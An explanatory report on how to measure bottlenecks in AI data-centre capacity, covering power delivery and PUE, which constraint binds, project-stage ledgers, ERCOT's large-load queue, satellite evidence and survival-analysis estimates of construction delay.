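# Indicators of data-centre bottlenecks: grid connection times, power prices, cooling and utilisation

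## From purchased chips to running computers: the quantities involved

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. AI data centres hold thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which train AI models and answer users' requests. They differ from older data centres chiefly in using more power in the same space. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the power use of an ordinary server rack (a cabinet of computers) at around 10 kilowatts (kW) and that of a rack of 72 recent NVIDIA GPUs at more than 100 kW.

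After delivery, such racks can't compute anything until they are in a finished hall with a live power connection and enough cooling to remove heat as fast as they produce it. The hall, the connection or the cooling can be late. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* relays an October 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon was keeping some NVIDIA racks in warehouses because certain sites lacked power. A hall can also have power but lack chips. Telling these cases apart requires figures for power, cooling, space and chips in the same unit, which companies seldom publish.

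### From the grid to the chip, and back out to the air

Grid power arrives at high voltage because delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, which reduces losses. At the site's substation, transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate and protect circuits, then divides the supply among the buildings. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. Another transformer lowers the voltage to about 480 volts. An uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with its converters, covers any outage until the backup generators start, and distribution units feed the racks.

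Inside the rack, power shelves convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and pass it to a metal bar that supplies every tray of computers. Converters on each tray reduce it to about 12 volts, and then to about 1 volt at the chip. NVIDIA fits eight shelves of 33 kW each to its GB200 rack, which consumes about 120 kW, so that half the shelves can carry the whole load if the others fail. The shelves' combined rating is 264 kW, more than twice what the rack consumes. Adding up equipment ratings overstates consumption at every level of a data centre, because much of the equipment is spare.

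Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. In the GB300 NVL72, the successor rack with 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, liquid carries away about 90% of the heat and air carries away 10%, according to Lenovo, which sells a version of the rack. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers it to a separate loop of building water. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, then moves the heat outdoors. Epoch AI describes two common arrangements. Air-cooled chillers draw outside air over their coils, while water-cooled chillers pass the heat to another water loop, which a cooling tower cools by evaporation.

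The 10% of the heat that leaves in air comes to about 14 kW on a rack drawing 142 kW. That is more than the entire output of an ordinary rack, so a hall with liquid pipework cannot run these machines without substantial air handling as well.

### What a megawatt figure counts

IT power is the electrical power that servers, storage and networking draw, in megawatts (MW). Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the power used at each level for a site of GB200 racks at full load. For every watt that the GPUs draw, the servers draw 1.53 watts, including the GPUs. Total IT power is 1.14 times the servers' power, and facility power is 1.4 times IT power, so the facility draws 2.44 watts for every watt that the GPUs draw. Of 100 MW of facility power, about 71 MW reaches IT equipment, including about 41 MW that reaches the GPUs. The ratios come largely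 from reference designs and specifications, and real sites vary.

Overhead is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility energy divided by IT energy, normally over a year. Peak PUE is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It tends to be higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days, while an annual average includes the winter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* records an average PUE of 1.09 across Google's data centres in 2025, but assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, including Google) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless better evidence is available.

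Sizing a site requires the peak figure. With 60 MW of facility power, dividing by the peak figure of 1.2 gives 50 MW for computers, while dividing by 1.09 gives 55 MW. A site built for 55 MW of computers would lack power for about 35 GB300 racks on the hottest afternoon.

Load factor is the average power drawn divided by the peak power drawn over the same period. Many published percentages look like load factors but use a different denominator. For example, Epoch AI puts the average consumption of the 96 AI data centres it covers at 60–80% of capacity, rather than of peak power drawn. A site that averages 36 MW, peaks at 48 MW and could draw 60 MW has a load factor of 75% but uses an average of 60% of its capacity.

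Peak demand also depends partly on design. NVIDIA reports that energy storage in the GB300's power supplies cut a rack's peak grid demand by 30% while the rack trained a language model. If the same holds for whole sites, their owners can plan for a power demand closer to the average.

A phase is a part of a campus that the developer builds and switches on as a unit. It is energised when it has both permission and the physical means to draw power at its intended connection. Energisation is one of several stages between an announcement and a working site, and a phase can be energised before it contains any computers.

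The phrase "a 100 MW data centre" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that a utility or landlord has contracted to supply 100 MW, perhaps years from now, and until some of that power is energised the site can run no GPUs. It may also mean that the whole facility can draw 100 MW, or that the computers alone can. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a facility that draws 100 MW has 71 MW for its computers, enough for roughly 36,000 GPUs in GB300 racks at 142 kW each. If the computers alone draw 100 MW, the site needs 140 MW at the substation and can run roughly 51,000 GPUs.

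Companies can have far more power under contract than in operation. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), reported about 590 MW of "active" power in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), around a fifth of the 2.9 gigawatts (GW) it had contracted. By the end of June 2026, according to The Energy Mag, it had 1.5 GW active and about 3.7 GW contracted, or around two-fifths. The gap between facility and IT power is proportionally smaller but still amounts to gigawatts. Epoch AI puts the 96 sites it covers at 19.6 GW of facility power and 15.1 GW of IT power.

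### The smallest of four amounts

Once everything is in megawatts of IT power, a simple relation gives the amount that a site can use:

**Usable IT power = the smallest of (energised power ÷ peak PUE; installed cooling; fitted-out hall space; power needed by the chips on hand)**

Energised power includes on-site generation that is ready to run. This matters at sites such as OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas, where the plan was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lights as well as computers, so its rated capacity lies between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI divides that capacity by a "cooling overhead" to find the IT power it can support.

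Hall space is best measured in megawatts because floor area is rarely the limit. A hall with 100 rack positions at 10 kW each has 1 MW of capacity, enough for seven GB300 racks regardless of how much floor is left empty. To estimate the power that chips need, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for switches and other equipment outside the servers.

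A constraint *binds* if relaxing it alone would raise usable IT power. A hypothetical campus has 100 MW contracted, of which the utility has energised 60 MW. Its peak PUE is 1.2, so the energised power supports 50 MW of IT power. The owner has installed cooling for 40 MW, fitted out halls for 55 MW and bought chips that need 70 MW. The table shows the campus's current position and then three changes the owner might consider, with all figures in MW of IT power.

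| Case | Power | Cooling | Halls | Chips | Usable | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 50 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 40 | Cooling |
| Utility energises all 100 MW | 83 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 40 | Cooling |
| Cooling rises to 60 MW | 50 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 50 | Power |
| Both changes | 83 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 55 | Halls |

Cooling limits the campus to 40 MW of IT power. At that load the site draws 48 MW (40 × 1.2) and leaves 12 MW of its live grid connection idle, so more grid power would add nothing. A casual observer would probably still blame the utility, because 40 MW of the contract is outstanding. Adding 10 MW of cooling would raise usable IT power by 10 MW, but another 10 MW would add nothing because power would then be the limit. If cooling stood at exactly 50 MW, the two limits would be equal, and the owner would have to expand both to raise usable IT power.

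Schneider Electric (2025), which makes power and cooling equipment, designed a reference hall with NVIDIA for GB300 racks that draw up to 142 kW each. At that rating, 40 MW can power 281 racks, or about 20,000 GPUs, ignoring all other IT equipment. The chips on hand would fill about 490 racks, so more than 200 racks would have no power.

This count is approximate because the number of chips per megawatt is not constant. Lenovo gives the same rack a design power of 135 kW and a peak of up to 155 kW, which would change the total to about 21,000 or 18,500 GPUs respectively. Keeping 142 kW and applying Epoch AI's allowance for other IT equipment lowers it to just under 18,000. NVIDIA also advertises design and control methods that it says can fit up to 40% more GPUs within the same site power, though that is a vendor's upper figure.

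The diagnosis also depends on the peak PUE. If it were above 1.5, the campus's 60 MW would support less than 40 MW of IT power, and the grid connection, rather than cooling, would be the binding constraint. Outsiders usually have to guess the peak PUE, although the owner knows it. Epoch AI, which works largely from satellite images and permits, reckons that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. With that margin of error, an outside estimate of 40 MW of cooling is consistent with anything from 29 to 56 MW, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether cooling or power was limiting this campus.

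The relation also leaves out networking and testing of the installation, so it gives an upper limit on operating capacity, the capacity at which installed computers are observed to run.

### Why the binding constraint moves

The four amounts grow in steps of very different sizes. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* rates one repeating block of GB200 racks at 1.2 MW, while Epoch AI estimates that a single building at Stargate Abilene has about 147 MW of facility power. Chips can arrive every week and buildings every few months. Chips may therefore be the limit when a new building opens, but a quarter later the building may be full and the next one late.

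The suppliers behind each amount also work to different timetables. Song and colleagues give 18 to 36 months as typical for constructing a data centre and 5 to 10 years for the grid work, and they note that some finished buildings could not connect. Construction can also cause delays. In late 2025, one of CoreWeave's outside developers had fallen behind schedule on an important site, as SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025) reported. Management attributed such delays to the construction of powered shells (buildings with an electricity supply but no computer halls fitted out) and not to a lack of power, according to a summary on the investor site Alpha Spread. This is the company's own explanation, reported second-hand, so it deserves some caution. It is still compatible with Song and colleagues' account, since grid work can take longer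 than construction in general even if construction is what delays a particular site.

Company totals can hide shortages at individual sites. A firm might have two campuses, each with enough cooling and hall space. The first has power for 50 MW of IT load but chips for only 20 MW, while the second has power for 20 MW and chips for 50 MW. The firm's totals are 70 MW of power and 70 MW of chips, which show no shortage. But each campus can use only 20 MW, so the firm runs 40 MW until it moves chips to the first campus or gets more power at the second. National totals can hide the same mismatch, so it is better to count by phase.

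No single indicator covers both the present and the future. Orders and permits are leading indicators that appear months or years before capacity does, and some of that capacity never arrives. Epoch AI notes that the developer Crusoe scaled back its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Metered load is a lagging indicator. It is proof that equipment drew power, but it is available only afterwards and is not enough to identify the constraint. A meter reading of 48 MW at the hypothetical campus would be equally consistent with a shortage of cooling and with ample cooling but only 40 MW of chips. If the owner's records also contained an order for another 20 MW of chillers, a cooling shortage would become much more likely, and one could forecast that the new chillers would raise usable IT power to 50 MW, but no further without more energised power.

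## The stages of a project and the evidence for each

A permit, a chiller order and a meter reading are evidence of different stages of a project, but published totals of data-centre capacity often mix these stages. A stage ledger separates the stages. It has a row for each phase of a project and records when the phase entered each stage, how many megawatts of facility or IT power are involved, and which document or observation proves it. The table gives a test for each of seven stages.

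| Stage | What proves entry | What does not | Common misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A dated public statement naming the developer, site and size | A company-wide spending or capacity target | Giving the whole campus the opening date of its first phase |
| Site controlled | A deed, signed purchase agreement or long lease | A non-binding letter of intent, or a rezoning application | Describing talks over land as a purchase |
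| Power and permits secured | A signed grid or generation contract for the phase's megawatts, plus final permits | A place in a grid queue, or an application under review | Treating a permit to build as a right to draw power |
| Under construction | Dated images of foundations or walls for that phase | A groundbreaking ceremony, or cleared land alone | Counting the whole campus when one building is under way |
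| Equipment installed | Cooling and electrical equipment in place, and racks confirmed by the owner | A finished roof, or an equipment order | Calling a building complete when it has no cooling |
| Energised | Approval to draw a stated number of megawatts, plus a working connection | A finished substation, or a supply contract | Describing contracted power as live |
| Operating | Metered load, or direct evidence that the computers are running | Approval to energise, or delivery of chips | Reporting rated capacity as current use |

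Projects don't always pass through the stages in this order. Vantage Data Centers is building Stargate Frontier, a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, which will run on on-site gas engines. The engines' supplier, VoltaGrid, at first had an air permit for only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. In November 2026 Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. By then construction was well under way. A single status for the whole campus would have been misleading, because the early phases may have had all the permitted power they needed while later ones had none.

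### Why each phase needs its own row

In February 2025 a developer called Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with the first 50 MW due by the third quarter of 2026. Some public estimates have all 1.2 GW arriving in 2026, but *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) points out that the company never claimed this. If the first phase missed its date, anyone using those estimates would record 1,200 MW as late when only 50 MW was due.

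The first phase seems to be behind schedule. Cloudburst broke ground on it in November 2025 and moved the target to the fourth quarter of 2026, but images available in June 2026 showed no building shell. In the ledger, 50 MW would be at the very beginning of construction, and the other 1,150 MW would be at an earlier stage with no 2026 date.

Stargate Abilene shows the same problem at a site that is nearly finished. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had six of the campus's eight buildings, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building. Epoch AI lists the whole campus at 824 MW of IT power, eight times as much, so its figure evidently includes the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that they came online around 1 November, but Oracle hasn't confirmed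 this.

A ledger would therefore have six rows based on a company statement and two based on an outside estimate. Oracle described the six buildings as "delivered". That word alone doesn't establish that all six were operating, because a landlord may deliver a building before the tenant installs any computers.

### Land, power and permits

A company can announce a project without committing much to it. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due to start in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no later news of it and no physical progress in satellite images. In June 2025, APR Energy said the first phase of a possible 400 MW campus in Texas would start in early 2026, though it was still looking for developers and customers.

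Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, and they offer a simple test for moving beyond this stage. A project generally starts to become credible when it has secured at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

- Land, through a completed purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long-term ground lease, an exclusivity agreement, or ownership by an affiliate or shell company.
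- A defined power solution, meaning a grid connection or the procurement of on-site generation.
- Approved permits for construction and, where the site has its own generation, for air pollution.

SemiAnalysis also considers orders for equipment with long lead times crucial, because they require deposits. It sells its project data to investors and suppliers, and the article promotes that product while attacking rival estimates. The article doesn't give the share of projects that passed the test and then opened on time, so the test works best as a rule of thumb for sorting announcements.

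The minimum of two also lets through projects that have no electricity. On 3 August 2026, for example, ERCOT, which operates most of Texas's grid, paused approvals to energise data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. In September the governor told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause. A developer could therefore have passed the test by owning the land and holding a new air permit, without permission to draw grid power.

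On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection but requires more evidence than a grid contract does. In New Mexico, STACK Infrastructure is developing a campus for Oracle that was to run on two gas-fired power plants. The state's environment department received the permit applications in November 2025 and ruled them complete in January 2026, which allowed the review to proceed but was not an approval. In one application, the developer listed 34 turbines of two makes, with the mix "depending on availability for purchase".

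Oracle withdrew both applications in April and applied to use fuel cells instead. These would emit far less nitrogen oxide but depended on the same new gas pipeline, which had not received federal approval. In June Oracle still expected to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that first power would come in 2029. A phase with on-site power should therefore count as having secured power only when there is evidence of all three of an order for specific machines, a final air permit and a supply of fuel.

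Permit files are useful even before the regulator decides, because applicants have to describe what they plan to build. Nearly every data centre needs an air permit, since its diesel backup generators pollute when they run. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications often also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Building and water permits can add other details. One permit document for a Google site in Omaha gives the flow of water through its cooling towers, and Epoch AI used that figure to check an estimate it had made from images.

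Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that some sites, including a growing number of the largest, have much less backup. Estimates based on generators alone would be too low for those sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For example, construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, which an earlier permit could not have shown. Some local governments don't publish their permits online.

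Company documents can be more exact, though companies choose much of what goes into them. In its 2024 impact report, Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, gave both the power capacity and the number of GPUs. More often a company gives a total for several sites, as Core Scientific did when it told investors it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. Such a total can't go into a row of the ledger until someone works out which buildings it covers.

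### What is visible from above

Satellite images give independent evidence of the middle stages. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, and Epoch AI uses them to date land clearing, the first work on buildings and the completion of roofs. Finer images cost money. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sets out what an analyst can identify at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or better:

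- Data halls are usually the largest buildings on the site, with pale roofs that are flat or gently sloped. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.
- Backup generators are narrow rectangles in evenly spaced rows along the halls, without fans. Gas turbines for the main supply are larger and have round exhaust stacks.
- Substations in the United States are usually open, flat grey areas with transformers and metal frames.
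- Cooling towers stand in clusters and have large circular fans. Air-cooled chillers look like boxes or shipping containers, and their small fans show up clearly only in images finer than 30 centimetres per pixel.

None of these signs appears at every site. Most water-cooled chillers are indoors, and substations may be too in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A site whose electricity comes from a distant power station may have no main generators on site.

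Installed chillers are better evidence of progress than a finished shell, because the shell can be completed long before the equipment that makes the building usable. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw the shell go up very quickly at a campus in New Jersey that the developer DataOne is building for the neocloud Nebius. In September 2025 an executive said the first building, of 50 MW, was about to be delivered. Images from that month showed only enough chillers for 25 MW going onto the roof, and the second batch was still not fully in place on 15 December. Several buildings at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, had no chillers on 29 October 2025, two months before the company's deadline for delivering the 250 MW to CoreWeave.

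A visible chiller does not prove that a phase is energised or operating. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. In its study, the Federation of American Scientists accepts that ordinary images can't reveal the chips inside, but defends using them to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Its two case studies, of a Khazna data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, found inconsistencies between company announcements and activity on the ground. Two sites are too few to show how common such inconsistencies are.

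Heim and Pilz's objection is strongest for the last two stages. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a data centre is operating, since running computers give off heat. These images can show that some equipment is running, but a warm building may be half empty. Only metered load or a statement from the owner can establish how many megawatts the site is using.

### How much of the world Epoch AI can see

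Epoch AI combines all these sources in its public list of AI data centres. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and it sees a significant chance of completion. This rule excludes most of the speculative projects that inflate other lists, but it also omits credible campuses until construction begins and limits most of Epoch AI's forecasts to the next two or three years. With some exceptions, the list also leaves out data centres that began operating before 2024.

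As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It compares the computing capacity of the listed sites with a world total that it derives from chip sales. The interval implies a world total between about 1.3 and 3.3 times the list's total. A rise in the list's total is weak evidence of how fast worldwide capacity is growing, because Epoch AI may have found existing sites as well as new ones.

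Some of the gaps are systematic. Epoch AI's method works poorly on the standard buildings of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Such a building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI chips. Sites under 100 MW attract less publicity and are easier to miss, though together they could hold a significant amount of computing capacity. Even at a site Epoch AI knows well, it may not know which company uses the computers, because many rental deals are secret. Adding up the listed sites for one AI company could therefore easily leave out a large part of its capacity.

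Epoch AI tries to obtain several power estimates for each site on the list, using different kinds of evidence. For Stargate Abilene, it chose a figure of 147 MW per building after comparing six estimates of facility power, which range from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from direct reports of power capacity and others from its models of cooling equipment and AI chips.

Estimates for the eight buildings together range from 1,112 MW to 1,520 MW. The difference of 408 MW is nearly as much as three more buildings would use, even though this is one of the best-documented AI sites in the world. All the estimates put the campus above a gigawatt, but power estimates alone can't show whether six, seven or eight buildings are operating, so counting the buildings directly is safer.

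Using several sources also guards against larger mistakes. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a building that was clearly too small for it. Without the building's size as a check, the error could have added more capacity to the list than the whole Abilene campus has.

### ERCOT's five categories

Grid operators learn about projects through requests for power. ERCOT sorts requests from large loads (in Texas, single customers of 75 MW or more) into five categories, defined in its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). Its monthly report for April 2026 gives a figure for each category (ERCOT, 2026). The figures are for demand at the grid connection, so they are closer to facility power than to IT power.

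| ERCOT category | GW | Share of total | Nearest stage in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% | Announced, and sometimes not even that |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% | Before power is secured |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% | Part of the way to securing power |
| Approved to energise but not operational | 3.2 | 0.7% | Energised, if the physical connection is ready |
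| Observed energised | 5.9 | 1.3% | Operating |
| **Total requested by 2033** | **445.8** | **100%** | |

"No studies submitted" means ERCOT is tracking a request but doesn't yet have enough information to start reviewing it. The category also includes megawatts that ERCOT reviewed and did not approve. If a developer asked for 500 MW and ERCOT approved 300 MW, the other 200 MW would return to this category until someone found a way to connect them or the developer cancelled. Part of the 321 GW may therefore come from projects that are well advanced.

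A request moves to "under ERCOT review" when ERCOT has the studies of how the load would affect the grid. The next category contains projects whose studies ERCOT has approved. It is called "Section 9.5 Requirements Met" in the April report, after a part of ERCOT's planning guide, and "Planning Studies Approved" in the definitions published in March. The two names may not cover exactly the same projects. Being in this category doesn't prove that a project has site control or building permits, or that construction has started.

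The last two categories require ERCOT's approval to energise. "Observed energised" covers loads that ERCOT has seen operating, but the name is misleading because the amount is the highest power each load has ever drawn. A site that once reached 100 MW and now draws 20 MW still counts as 100 MW. The peaks may also have occurred at different times, so the grid may never have supplied all 5.9 GW at once.

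The 3.2 GW in the other category probably includes unused capacity at sites that are already running, as well as sites that haven't started. Together the two categories come to 9.1 GW, close to the 9,042 MW that ERCOT had approved in total by March. If they covered only the observed peaks of running sites and the capacity of entirely idle ones, their sum would probably fall short of the approved total.

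These figures include cryptocurrency mines. In December 2025 the queue stood at 225.8 GW, of which data centres made up 72.9%, cryptocurrency mines 8.8%, combined sites 1.2%, and hydrogen production and industry the rest, according to Wang (2025), in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*. The mines' share was almost 20 GW, more than three times the total that ERCOT later counted as operating.

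The queue has since shifted further towards data centres, but its current mix is a poor guide to what is already running. Most operating sites applied before the recent surge in AI projects, so mines may well make up a larger share of the 5.9 GW than of the queue. The 5.9 GW is therefore not a measure of Texas's AI capacity.

### Why 5.9 out of 445.8 is not a success rate

Operating load is 1.3% of the total requested. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's presentations, makes a similar comparison and puts observed load at 0.9% of requests. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the chance that a requested megawatt will ever be built, because most of the requests are too recent for their projects to have been completed.

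ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) records a queue of about 410 GW on 26 March 2026, up 178 GW since the end of 2025, which implies about 232 GW at the start of the year. If 5.9 GW had been operating throughout, operating capacity's share of the queue would have fallen from 2.5% to 1.4% in three months, even if no project had failed. White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025) gives 156 GW requested in June 2025, though that chart ran to 2030 and the April 2026 total runs to 2033.

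Cancellations distort the ratio in the opposite direction, making the success rate look higher when more projects fail. If developers withdrew 200 GW of requests from the April queue, the operating share would rise from 1.3% to 2.4%.

Measuring a real success rate requires tracking a fixed group of requests over time. In a hypothetical case, developers request 10 GW in 2022, and 4 GW of it is operating by the end of 2026. They request another 90 GW during 2026, none of which is operating yet. A snapshot at the end of 2026 gives 4 GW out of 100 GW, or 4%, but 40% of the capacity requested in 2022 is operating. The same calculation for Texas requires each request's submission date and eventual outcome, and the April table includes neither.

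The real rate could still be low. Texas requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. If a developer files for one data centre at three locations, at most a third of the requested megawatts can be built, even if the project succeeds. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June 2026 that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of the 410 GW as phantom demand, but they don't publish their reasoning for each project. Their figure is close to the amount for which ERCOT had received no studies.

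Later totals don't change this picture much. ERCOT reported about 438 GW of requests to its board in June, of which more than 300 GW had no studies, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. By August the queue had reached 474 GW. The amount approved to energise was 8,926 MW in June, slightly less than in March, according to that month's operational overview (ERCOT, 2026). The highest loads observed during June totalled 3,966 MW, less than 5.9 GW partly because the June figure excludes peaks from earlier months.

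### The same words in different trackers

In September 2026 ERCOT sorted its large loads again, this time to decide which would enter Batch Zero, its first study of many projects together. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) reports that the classifications of 3 September were conditional and that developers could dispute them. According to National Law Review, ERCOT placed 204 projects (66.4 GW) in "base load" and 158 projects (127.9 GW) in "studied load", and excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW).

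These classes don't match the five categories. In the spring, Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process* described the proposed base load class as including both projects that were already energised and others that were merely mature, with completed studies and equipment procurement. The class therefore covers every stage in the ledger from secured power to operation. The three classes also total 735 projects and 496.5 GW, whereas the queue in August had more than 1,800 requests and 474 GW. ERCOT must have counted on a different basis, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would not show how many projects had advanced since April.

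Utilities' terms can cause the same confusion. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* proposes a sequence of requested, qualified, studied, contracted, allocated and energised, in which a contract comes after the studies. But AEP Texas, a single utility, reported 41 GW of contracted load through 2030 in its first-quarter 2026 results. In April, only 31.1 GW across all of ERCOT's territory had met the study requirements or gone further. Unless the two counted load very differently, some of AEP Texas's contracted load had not yet met the study requirements.

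AEP Texas requires customers to prove site control and financial capability or commitment, pay for construction upfront and disclose overlapping requests. In the ledger, meeting these requirements would establish site control and part of what is needed for secured power. It would not show that the grid can deliver the power on the date the customer wants, and AEP notes that timing depends on available resources.

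Trackers that start from permits have another limitation, because they count generators that developers may not have ordered. Cleanview, which also sells its data, counted about 26 GW of permitted on-site gas generation for Texas data centres in November 2026. This is more than the 19.6 GW of facility power at all 96 sites on Epoch AI's worldwide list. The two figures are compatible, because Cleanview counts permitted generators, while Epoch AI counts capacity at the data centres themselves. Some of the permitted engines may also be spares. To enter any of the 26 GW in the ledger as secured power, an analyst would have to match each permit to a phase and find the orders for its engines and the contract for its gas.

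## Measuring delay stage by stage

The stage ledger shows how far each phase has got. To measure delay, it must also record the date the phase entered each stage and every date anyone has promised for a later stage, along with the megawatts promised and the date of the promise. Old promises must stay in the record when new ones replace them, because otherwise a project that has postponed its opening three times will appear to be on schedule.

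Core Scientific's work for CoreWeave shows why each promised delivery date needs to be recorded with the capacity it covers. Knuhtsen and colleagues recount that the company, in its results for the third quarter of 2024, planned to begin delivering space by the end of June 2025. A quarter later it promised 250 MW by the end of 2025, and reported permitting problems connected with a 70 MW expansion at Denton. The two dates refer to different milestones, the first delivery and the delivery of 250 MW, so the six months between them don't measure a delay.

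### Time in stage, slip and conversion

Time in stage runs from the day a phase enters a stage to the day it leaves, or to today if it is still there. The result depends heavily on which event marks the start. At the campus DataOne is building for Nebius in Vineland, New Jersey, Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to 31 May 2024. SynMax, which monitors construction from satellites and drones, gives 22 February 2025 in *Still Cold* (2026). If the first building was complete at the end of January 2026, it took 20 months from the earlier date and 11 from the later one.

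Images also give a range of dates, not an exact one. An image of the same building from 15 December 2025 showed chillers missing, and Epoch AI's first sharp image of the full set is from 15 April 2026. On that evidence alone, the building got its last chillers sometime in those four months. The ledger should record both dates.

Slip is a milestone's actual or currently expected date minus the date first promised. For a future milestone, the record has to include the source of the expected date, because sources can disagree. Oracle and SemiAnalysis, for example, differ by about two years over the New Mexico campus.

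Slip depends on how ambitious the promise was as well as how fast the work went. A developer that promises a building in four months and takes ten has slipped by six months, while one that promises 24 months and takes 24 hasn't slipped, even though it took more than twice as long. Slip also can't be measured without a promised date. QTS, a developer, publishes the status of its projects, but Amazon, Meta, Vantage and the Stargate partners don't share their timelines, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Time in stage is therefore better for comparing developers, but slip matters more to a customer that has ordered chips to arrive on the promised date.

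The conversion rate is the share of a cohort's megawatts that reaches the next stage within a stated time. It is worth calculating by project as well. Suppose ten phases totalling 1,000 MW start construction in the same quarter. Nine have 50 MW each and energise within 24 months, while the tenth has 550 MW and does not. The 24-month conversion rate is 90% by project but only 45% by megawatts. Available megawatts limit how many chips can run, but a single campus can greatly change the rate by megawatts. The rate by project is a better guide to whether a typical developer will finish on time.

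Conversion, like the success rate of ERCOT's queue, must be measured on a fixed cohort, so the 24-month rate for phases that started in 2025 won't be known until the end of 2027. Including the phases that have already energised but leaving out the others as too recent makes the rate too high.

### Phases that are still waiting

The same problem affects averages of time in stage. Suppose ten phases start construction. Four energise, after 12, 14, 18 and 24 months. The other six are still waiting after 10, 13, 16, 20, 26 and 30 months. The four finished phases took 17 months on average, but this figure excludes two phases that have already waited longer than any of the four took.

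Quick projects finish first, so averaging only finished projects understates the delay. The bias is worst in a boom, when most construction is recent. If no developer in a region started before mid-2025, no finished phase there can have taken more than about 18 months, even if the rest will take longer. Averaging all ten waits, as if the six unfinished ones had ended today, gives 18.3 months, which is also too low because those six waits will get longer.

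Medical researchers face this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which uses each unfinished case for as long as it has been observed. Applied to construction, it is:

**Share still waiting = the product, over every completion so far, of (1 − completions ÷ phases still at risk)**

A phase is at risk in a given month if it has been under construction for at least that long and had not energised before then. The phase that has waited only 10 months so far is not at risk at month 12, because nobody knows yet whether it will energise by then. That leaves nine phases at risk at month 12, when the first completion occurs.

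| Month of completion | Phases at risk | Calculation | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 1 × (1 − 1/9) | 0.889 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.889 × (1 − 1/7) | 0.762 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.762 × (1 − 1/5) | 0.610 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.610 × (1 − 1/3) | 0.406 |

Between months 12 and 14, the number at risk falls by two because one phase has energised and another has been observed for only 13 months. The share still waiting first drops below half at month 24, so the median time from construction to energisation is 24 months. This is seven months longer than the average for the finished phases.

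Ten phases are too few for a precise answer. By Greenwood's formula, the standard error of the share still waiting at 24 months is about 0.2, so a rough 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 0.8. Because the median alone looks more certain than it is, an analyst with so few cases should publish the whole curve and the number at risk at each step.

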